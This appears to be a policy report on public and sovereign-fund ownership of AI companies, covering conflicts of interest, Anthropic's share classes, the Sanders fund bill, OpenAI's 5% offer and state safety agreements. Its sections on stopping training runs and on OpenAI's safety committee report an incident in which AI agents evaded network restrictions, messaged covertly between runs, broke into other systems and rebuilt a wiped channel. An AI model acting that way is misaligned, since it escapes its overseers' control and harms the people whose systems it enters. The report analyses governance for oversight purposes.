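Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the government owns 10% of it, and a new safety rule would lower its value by 5%. The shareholders would lose $5 billion, including $500 million for the government. If the rule would spare the public $8 billion of harm, the government should adopt it. But the $500 million loss would appear in the government's accounts as soon as the share price fell, while nobody could identify the people the rule saved. An official who has to defend the portfolio's value may therefore give the loss too much weight.

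The rule would reduce the government's tax revenue even if it owned no shares. If the company pays the full 21% federal tax on its profits, a $5 billion loss to shareholders corresponds to about $6.3 billion before tax, and the Treasury loses the other $1.3 billion. That is more than twice the $500 million it loses on its 10% stake. Governments routinely regulate profitable companies despite losing tax revenue, so a stake of ordinary size is unlikely to stop them from regulating altogether.

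The stake tempts the government more when a decision favours one company over another. If a rule shifts $5 billion of value from the partly owned company to an American rival, tax revenue stays about the same, but the government loses $500 million on its shares. It could avoid that loss by writing a rule that suits the company it partly owns, or by inspecting the rival more closely.

A stake also gives a government more reason to avoid some penalties than others. If it owns 10% of a company and fines it $100 million, it loses $10 million as a shareholder but collects the $100 million. Lower Saxony likewise gained more than it lost when its prosecutors fined Volkswagen. Banning a dangerous product lowers the value of the government's shares and brings in nothing. A government that thought mainly about money would prefer the fine, even when only a ban would protect people. Nvidia's export payments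 give officials a similar reason to avoid banning the exports.

### The OECD's advice to separate the roles

The *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015, revised 2024), issued by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls for "a clear separation" between owning companies and regulating their markets. The OECD also recommends that governments put their ownership rights in a single agency if they can, and that they not exempt state-owned companies from laws or enforcement. It acknowledges that regulators face "intra-governmental friction" when they act against a company the government controls.

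The guidelines are not binding, and they cover a minority stake only if the state controls the company in some other way. Intel would hardly qualify, since Commerce has promised to vote with the board on most matters. US Steel might, depending on how much power the golden share's vetoes give the government. Still, the reasoning behind the guidelines applies to smaller stakes. Moving the chip shares from Commerce to another agency would at least free Commerce's export-licensing officials from responsibility for the shares' value.

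Separating the regulator from the owner may not be enough. The regulators that Konisky and Teodoro studied were mostly separate from the local governments that owned the facilities, yet they seem to have fined public facilities less often than private ones. In Washington, the agency that held the stake and the agency that regulated the company would also answer to the same president, who could tell the regulator to protect a company he had praised.

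The OECD also wants governments to respect the independence of a company's board and stay out of its management. They may set broad expectations, including how much risk the company should take, and check whether it meets them. An ownership agency that followed this advice could ask an AI company to set a limit on the risk from its models and report against it. The agency would leave the decision to delay a particular launch to the company's managers, or to a regulator with the legal power to order it.

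## State investment funds that own shares in AI companies

Hsu and colleagues studied environmental records and found no effect when the state shareholder was a sovereign wealth fund. Several such funds now own shares in the companies that train frontier AI models. Singapore has two, GIC and Temasek. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invests Qatar's income from oil and gas. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, helped found the technology investor MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, so its interest in AI is probably not only financial.

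### What the four funds own

All four funds have bought shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In May, it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

| Fund | Government | February round | May round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Led it with the investment firm Coatue | One of six co-leaders |
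| Temasek | Singapore | Took part | Took part |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | One of five co-leaders | Took part |
| QIA | Qatar | Took part | Not named |

Neither announcement gives the amount each fund paid or mentions any special rights. The stakes must be small, because the company sold a 7.9% stake to more than 35 investors in the February round and a 6.7% stake to almost as many in the May round.

GIC is the only one of the four funds with a published figure. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts GIC's investment at over $4.5 billion in three rounds, and its stake at about 1% after Anthropic's stock market listing in November. A 1% stake is plausible, because the same money would have bought 2.5% of Anthropic at the $183 billion valuation of the first round, in September 2025,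 and 0.5% at the valuation in May. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1% stake was worth about $15 billion, more than three times what GIC had paid.

MGX also joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Both MGX and QIA invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that December. SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also controls, bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026, so a fund that kept its investment now owns a small part of SpaceX.

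### Anthropic's reasons for taking Gulf money

Abu Dhabi became an Anthropic shareholder in 2024, although Anthropic had not sought its money. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic that year, and a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, bought the largest part for about $500 million. Those shares reportedly carried no voting rights. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

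In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was unhappy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He wanted a purely financial investment that gave the Gulf states no power over the company. He still opposed building large AI data centres there, because a government could seize or misuse the computing power.

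Critics called this hypocritical, since Amodei had often warned that authoritarian governments might use advanced AI to entrench themselves. In his memo, Amodei also raised the more practical concern that a fund with no votes can still hint that it will invest in the next round if the company does what the fund wants, perhaps by building a data centre in its country. He called this a form of soft power and proposed to refuse such requests.

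This soft power depends on how badly Anthropic needs the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The listing then brought in about $81 billion more, so the company could easily do without any one Gulf fund for now. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. It may well have to ask investors for money again, though as a listed company it can turn to far more of them.

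### How Anthropic sold shares without selling control

A company can raise money from a state while giving it almost no power, even without a contract like Intel's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes five classes of share. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) points out that only one of them was for sale.

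| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

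The founders' 50.1% also applies to the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. So if the founders vote together, the Class A shareholders cannot elect a director or pass a resolution that the founders oppose, even if all the Class A shareholders agree.

GIC presumably holds Class A shares in Anthropic, since Class N shares are mainly for business partners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google were to own a combined 28.4% of the company in Class N shares. The voting shares therefore make up at most 71.6% of the capital, and GIC's 1% of the company is about 1.4% of them. Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general votes, so GIC has about 0.7%. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting Class A shares, which would reduce GIC's share of the votes to about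 0.6% and leave the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

Even a very large stake need not carry votes, as Amazon's and Google's show. Amazon's stake is about fifteen times the size of GIC's, but it carries no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions. OpenAI limits its investors' control in another way, by letting a non-profit foundation appoint and remove the directors of the business.

Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led a $450 million round in Anthropic in May 2023 and gained representation on the board, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. The same list mentions no seat for GIC, which led a round more than sixty times as large. By 2026 Anthropic had so many willing investors that it had little reason to offer a board seat.

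The founders' control protects Anthropic's safety work from shareholders, state-owned or private, who want faster launches, but it also blocks those who want more caution. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts in fields such as AI safety and national security, meant to help the company balance profit against its public purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust will run the company only once enough of the founders have left. He also thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right and the founders became less careful, GIC could not use its votes to stop them.

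Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its shareholders one right that the founders cannot outvote. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty if they own at least $2 million of its shares. At the listing price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which any of the four funds could afford. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A fund would therefore probably lose a suit over the length of a safety test, though it might do better if the directors had never considered the risk.

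### No known effect on safety

There is no public evidence that any of the four funds has changed how an AI company tests, releases or secures its models. A fund could have raised such matters privately, and outsiders would not know. The funds' and companies' published statements concern money and growth.

GIC (2026) called its part in the February round an example of its "lifecycle investment approach". Its head of private equity praised Anthropic for setting a new standard for safety, performance and scale, which the company had presumably done before receiving GIC's money. In May, Anthropic listed safety and interpretability research first among the things it expected the new funding to advance, but it did not give an amount or mention any investor's wishes.

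After the listing, GIC's technology chief, Chris Emanuel, said the fund would stay invested and use its global network to help Anthropic expand (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*). A patient shareholder has more reason to care about an accident five years from now than one who plans to sell next month. But GIC's promise to stay also made a threat to sell less credible, and the fund had little other leverage because it held so few votes.

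### Norway's expectations and votes

Norway uses its shareholder rights much more openly. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the country's oil and gas income and owns on average about 1.5% of every listed company in the world. Norges Bank Investment Management, part of the central bank, runs it. The fund keeps about 70% of its money in shares, nearly all of them in listed companies such as Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet and Meta, and most of the rest in bonds.

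In August 2023 the fund's managers published their expectations of companies that develop or use AI. They expect boards to take responsibility for AI and understand its risks. They expect companies to be open about how they use AI, to be able to explain how their systems work, and to manage the risks to people, with humans overseeing the systems. The managers also called for government regulation of AI. A company can ignore these expectations, but the fund can respond by questioning the company's management or voting against its board. The expectations do not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it.

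The fund publishes most of its votes five days before the meeting, so other investors can follow its lead. In February 2024 it supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asking Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's board opposed the proposal, and it failed with 37.5% of the votes. Apple has no founder with extra votes, so the result was a fair measure of what investors thought. The fund owned little more than 1% of Apple, so most of the support came from others. More than a third is a lot for a proposal that the board opposes, and enough to worry managers who expect to face the same question next year.

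In December 2025, the fund backed a proposal at Microsoft for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal, which failed, bears on AI because Microsoft runs data centres around the world, but it has little to do with how the company tests its models. The fund also voted against keeping Satya Nadella as chairman because it objects to one person being both chairman and chief executive, but he kept both jobs.

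Norway's fund has even less chance of passing a proposal at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. If he opposes a proposal on AI, it fails. If all votes are cast and the proposal gets 20% of the total, just over half of the votes he does not control (20 of 39 percentage points) supported it. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes. The fund has long argued that each share should carry one vote, but the founders can also defeat proposals to adopt that rule.

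When Norway's state investment fund votes on a shareholder proposal, the company learns what a large, patient investor wants, and its board may agree to part of the proposal to avoid another contested vote. This is an advantage over the American government's stake in Intel, because the Commerce Department would have to vote against such a proposal if Intel's board opposed it. But Norway has mostly asked for disclosure and board oversight, and no company is publicly known to have delayed or changed a model because of the fund.

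*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions that a fund like Norway's could put to an AI developer. The fund could ask who inside the company can stop the training or release of a model, and who is accountable for going ahead. It could also ask which outsiders check the decision, what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. To answer properly, the developer would give a name, a date, a number that others can verify, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has used or tested one.

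Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that large funds have a financial reason to ask about AI risks, because they also own shares in the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI to make decisions. If a faulty model makes the same mistake at hundreds of those companies, a fund with shares in nearly all of them cannot avoid the loss by moving its money between them. The argument applies better to Norway's fund, which holds small stakes in a very wide range of companies, than to MGX, which invests mainly in AI and technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues think, though, that investors have so far "priced speed, not risk".

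A company can answer these questions without a shareholder vote, so the founders' extra votes do not prevent it from answering. Norway's fund can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares on the stock exchange and ask its managers directly. If the managers declined, the fund could publish their refusal or sell its shares, but it could not outvote the founders.

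## Proposals for a US government stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the US government half of every class of shares in large AI companies, including the classes that let founders such as Anthropic's keep control. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. President Trump has welcomed the idea of a public stake but has not said how large it should be or what rights it should carry.

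### Which companies the Sanders bill covers and what they would pay

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would owe shares to the government if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year. Computing equipment includes the chips that go into AI data centres, so the bill covers Nvidia and probably part of Intel's business, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and only the AI business would owe shares.

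The bill calls the levy a 50% tax, payable in newly issued shares, and requires the Treasury to hold half of all the shares after the payment. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 new ones, since issuing 50 would give the government only a third of the company. In its critique *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, reads the text the same way. The existing owners would keep their 100 shares, but would own half of the company instead of all of it.

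Each company would have to give the government new shares of every class, in proportion to the shares that already exist. At Anthropic, the government would get half of the general votes, and the founders' class would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. The government would also receive half of the special shares that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to choose most of Anthropic's directors, which would weaken the trust. If the levy left out the founders' class, the government would get half of the other 49.9% of the general votes, or about 25%, and the founders would keep their majority.

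After the first payment, the levy would require a company to give the fund one new share for every share it issued to investors or employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion from new investors, making it worth $110 billion. The fund's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, although the fund has paid nothing. The new investors want shares worth the $10 billion they put in, so the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, half of all new investment would go to the fund at the earlier owners' expense. Frontier AI companies raise tens of billions of dollars to buy computing power, so the levy would give them a strong reason to borrow instead or grow more slowly.

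### The commission's votes, directors and payments

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

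Five of the seats are for people with backgrounds in labour, managing large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. The sponsor's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the AI seat as one for "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, so someone whose only experience was in deploying commercial chatbots could qualify after two years away from the industry.

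The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, goals the bill does not rank. It would also have to put as many of its own representatives on each company's board as its shares allow. Sanders had promised "equal representation" on each board in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article he wrote before introducing the bill, but the commission could end up filling every seat, because that normally takes only a majority of the votes cast. If the fund has 100 of 200 votes and the owners of 80 of the other 100 vote, the fund has 56% of the votes cast and can choose the whole board. If every private shareholder voted against it, the vote would be a tie.

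The bill also removes a usual obstacle for government directors, their duty of loyalty to the company. Shareholders could not sue a director chosen by the commission for putting public safety ahead of profit, or any other director who voted the same way.

Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,045 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Private owners would receive the other half of any dividend, so the companies would have to pay out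 $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not profitable, so the early payments would probably be far smaller.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

OpenAI's proposal would create a much smaller fund with fewer powers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, chief executive Sam Altman wants OpenAI and every other leading American AI developer to each put a 5% stake into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March 2026, its stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $127 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders's would, each person would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's stake.

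OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would not have to pay for them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that the two sides had not yet settled what votes the shares would carry. Votes would make little difference, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which owns 26% of the business, legally controls it. No report of the talks mentions a board seat, a right to see test results or a say over model releases.

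The government was already influencing releases without owning any shares. Six days before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Tom's Hardware adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), a CNN report, says the White House wanted OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Anthropic had to keep two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, switched off for most of June because the Commerce Department had placed export controls on them, the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware.

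A company in that position might offer shares in the hope of gentler treatment. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), an Axios article, reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said the offer looked like a political move to gain favour with the administration. Altman may also sincerely want the public to share in the profits. He had raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so the delay cannot fully explain the offer.

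### Trump, Anthropic and the state of the talks

Trump prefers voluntary deals to a levy. In June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. Axios reported him saying that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), he said that an arrangement with OpenAI "could be a beautiful thing". In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but no such fund exists. The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* explains that Congress would have to create one, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how that agency could invest, sell and spend.

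Anthropic has supported the idea of public funds with stakes in AI, and the Sanders bill quotes its suggestion that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior". Anthropic has not offered any of its own shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs, and about capital accounts, which would give each person investments of their own. Trump said he had discussed partnerships with companies including Anthropic. But in July a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Both statements could be true if the partnerships Trump meant did not involve shares.

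Neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement by early December 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the Sanders bill and no action since 18 June, when the Senate sent it to its finance committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which improves a new bill's chances of a hearing. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he has shown no interest in forcing companies to hand over half their shares.

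### Public boards and a golden share held in trust

Other designs give the public more control over the board without relying on a large holding. Abdul El-Sayed proposed one while running for the Senate in Michigan. His plan, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), supports Sanders's 50% stake but would also have the public appoint or elect more than half of the directors of every frontier AI company. On a board of ten, that means at least six, enough to pass a motion as well as block one. Each company's charter would have to include "first, do no harm" as an operating standard. A separate agency, modelled on the one that approves medicines, would evaluate frontier models before release.

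An older proposal would keep control away from both politicians and investors. Seger and colleagues' *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests giving a golden share to a perpetual purpose trust, which serves a purpose rather than particular people. A committee of ordinary citizens, either chosen by lottery as a representative sample of the public or elected by stakeholders, would run the trust. The share would have almost no financial value but could outvote all the others, making it much stronger than the golden share in US Steel, which can only veto listed decisions.

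Because the committee would not collect dividends, it would have no financial reason to hurry a launch. But most of its members would have no technical training, and the paper does not explain how they would learn what a company was doing. One Project's *How to Make AI* describes a less demanding role for such panels. A citizens' assembly, also selected by lottery, hears from experts and then decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards a company must have. People with technical skills would apply those limits. An assembly that takes months to reach a decision can't supervise a training run, but it could decide in advance which results should stop one.

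| Proposal | Stake | Votes and directors | Stated power over training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every class of share | Half of the votes; as many directors as these can elect | None |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Votes undecided; no board seat reported | None reported |
| Trump's idea | Voluntary, size not given | Not given | None |
| El-Sayed's plan | Half | A publicly chosen majority of directors | A separate agency tests models before release |
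| Seger and colleagues' trust | One golden share | Can outvote all other shares | None listed, but could replace the board |

None of these designs includes a share with a veto specifically for safety, such as the right to block a model's release if it fails a named test. A company could write such a veto into its charter, as US Steel did for plant closures.

### Whether a commission could stop a dangerous training run

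Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard detection can be. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, they built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

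A director who read the board's papers in June would probably have learned nothing about the problem, since the engineers had not yet recognised it. The Sanders bill doesn't require companies to report incidents to the commission or let its staff inspect training runs. However, Delaware law lets directors examine a company's records for purposes reasonably related to their position, and the bill would make public safety such a purpose. The commission could therefore have its directors ask for the network logs, which is far more than Commerce can do at Intel. But someone would first have to suspect a problem and know which logs to ask for.

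To judge the evidence, the commission would need people who understand how such models behave. It could hire staff with the fund's money, but the bill caps their pay at that of a fairly senior federal official, which is much less than AI companies pay good researchers. The commission would also have to find 500 directors if the bill covered 100 companies with ten-member boards and the commission filled half the seats. Directors at data-centre and robotics companies would not need to understand frontier models, but the commission would still have to recruit and supervise them.

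Suppose one of these directors discovers that a model in training has been breaking into other companies' computers. The commission chose five of the board's ten members. If only those five vote to halt the training, the motion fails on a tie and the training continues. If the company's rules required board approval at each stage of a run this size, the same five votes could block it. The commission could try to introduce such a rule through its shareholder votes. Since it would hold half of all the votes, it would need very little outside support unless the charter required a larger majority. The bill would therefore let the commission create a power to stop training, but without such a rule its directors could only argue for a halt.

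Stopping one company might also do little good if its rivals carried on. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the leading AI companies said that development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A shareholder with half the votes at every American frontier company would be unusually well placed to slow them all down. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that has the effect of coordinating competing companies' behavior. Companies compete partly on how soon they release new models, so a court might well forbid the commission to impose the same delay on all of them. The commission could perhaps vote for the same safety test at every company, though a rival might argue that this too affected competition.

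The American Action Forum makes the opposite complaint about this ban. It doubts that anyone could enforce it, because the commission's representatives would pursue the same goals at every company. American law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors for this reason. The concern is sound when it comes to prices and customers, but the public would want some coordination on dangerous experiments. A bill meant to improve safety should state when the commission may arrange it.

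### Political control

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments use even minority stakes to overrule a company's commercial decisions. Its best example is from 2015, when the French government temporarily raised its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%, at a cost of about $1.3 billion, to defeat a resolution that the carmaker's board supported. The resolution would have kept one vote per share, instead of the two that a new French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state. The government won and so kept its double votes.

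This shows that a determined state shareholder can beat a board, as supporters of public stakes hope. But France used its power to protect its own influence over the company, and an American government might do the same. R Street's other concern applies especially to AI, because the product is largely text that people rely on to form opinions. An owner that can choose a chatbot company's directors may be able to influence what the chatbot tells voters about the government. China's veto over ByteDance's choice of editor-in-chief shows that officials value such power.

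Sanders replies that a few executives now make these decisions and answer to nobody. He told reporters that a commission would at least be "accountable to the public", and his bill would make it publish its votes every quarter. The limits on party membership and dismissal should also make it harder for a president to take control of the commission. Still, members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection against dismissal when Trump removed two of them in March 2025. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has warned against public stakes partly because of what Democrats could do with them. Any powers one administration creates will pass to its opponents when they take office. A golden share that covered only defined safety decisions would carry less of this danger than half of the votes on everything.

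Some critics on the left share part of this concern. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could still control AI under public ownership. Under the Sanders bill, workers would have one representative among seven commissioners, and the president would choose that person from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader.

### Slower innovation and a stake in growth

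The American Action Forum predicts that companies with government directors would compete for political favour instead of for customers, and that innovation would slow. R Street blames Germany's late adoption of fast internet connections on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom, which lobbied to protect its old copper network. R Street also cites Airbus, where quarrels between the French and German governments over job cuts worsened the A380 airliner's troubles. But with those governments' support, Airbus also became Boeing's main rival. Because R Street opposes state ownership and chose these cases itself, they cannot show how often state ownership slows a company down.

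Sanders does not see slower development as a flaw and says that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Whether he is right depends on who else slows down. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the levy could drive companies abroad, where American safety rules might not apply to them. To prevent this, the bill would treat a company that moves its headquarters as American if the same owners keep more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stay in the United States. The bill could not stop researchers from leaving to start a company in another country.

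Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government could not neutrally regulate companies it partly owned, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The size of the proposed stake makes this a serious problem. If a long safety delay reduced the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the planned payment to each American would fall by about $105 a year. A politician who supported the delay would have to explain the smaller payment to every voter. A 5% stake in OpenAI would create a similar but weaker incentive, since a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the public about $4.3 billion, or less than $13 per person.

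Supporters can fairly reply that OpenAI's present investors would lose far more from a delay and have not been told to consider public safety, as the commission would be under the Sanders bill. A commission would probably be a more cautious owner than they are, but the government can regulate the companies without owning them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, shares Sanders's goals of public control and shared profits, according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). He nevertheless called the bill "absolutely nutty", because he expects the present owners to remain in charge and the government to acquire a conflict of interest. He would tax the companies and have the government build its own AI system. Taxes would still give the government an interest in the companies' profits, but officials would not have shares to protect.

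## Safety duties on AI companies without public ownership

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to agree in writing that a safety committee could stop a release, although neither state owned shares in the company. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake, about eight months later, included no right to delay a model's release. Three states have passed laws that impose safety duties on every large frontier AI company.

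### Why two states could bargain with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it proposed ending that control. The owners of an ordinary company can agree to change its purpose, but a charity's directors must use its assets for the purpose it was set up to serve. The public cannot easily enforce this duty, so the attorney general enforces it on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the people Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented in this case were "all of humanity".

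California had a similar role because its charity law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. Either attorney general could have challenged the restructuring in court. Jennings reviewed it for more than a year, with an investment bank advising her on the finances. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped its first plan and turned the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

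The states' bargaining power resembled the federal government's in the US Steel takeover, because in both cases officials could obstruct a deal that a company wanted to complete. Anthropic and Google are not charities, so no attorney general could use charity law to demand a safety committee from them.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. Delaware secured nearly the same terms.

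On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the two. If delaying a product would cost shareholders $500 million, the directors may not count that loss as a reason against the delay. They could still argue that the delay would deprive the public of a useful product, because the mission is to benefit humanity.

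The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The states kept much less power for themselves. California must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any of these changes:

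- a change of control of the company
- a change in the company's mission
- a reduction in the nonprofit's rights, including its sole right to appoint the company's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. The company's senior managers meet his office every quarter. He may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review changes on the 21-day list, such as a merger. He could not charge the nonprofit for an engineer to examine a model. No clause requires OpenAI to tell him about a failed test or a planned launch. According to the memorandum, he relied solely on what OpenAI had told him.

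### How the safety committee has used its power

When the states announced the agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, he said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

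The committee's record on OpenAI's July 2026 security incident is much less clear. About 700 of the company's AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The software that monitors the agents' reasoning was not running on those tests. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

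Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to help its part-time members. Every member except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The agreement required OpenAI to appoint, by late October 2026, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not done so by September. In July it added two directors to both boards, and each of these directors runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

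### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026), compares the three laws. California requires large developers to protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit serious risks. New York also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

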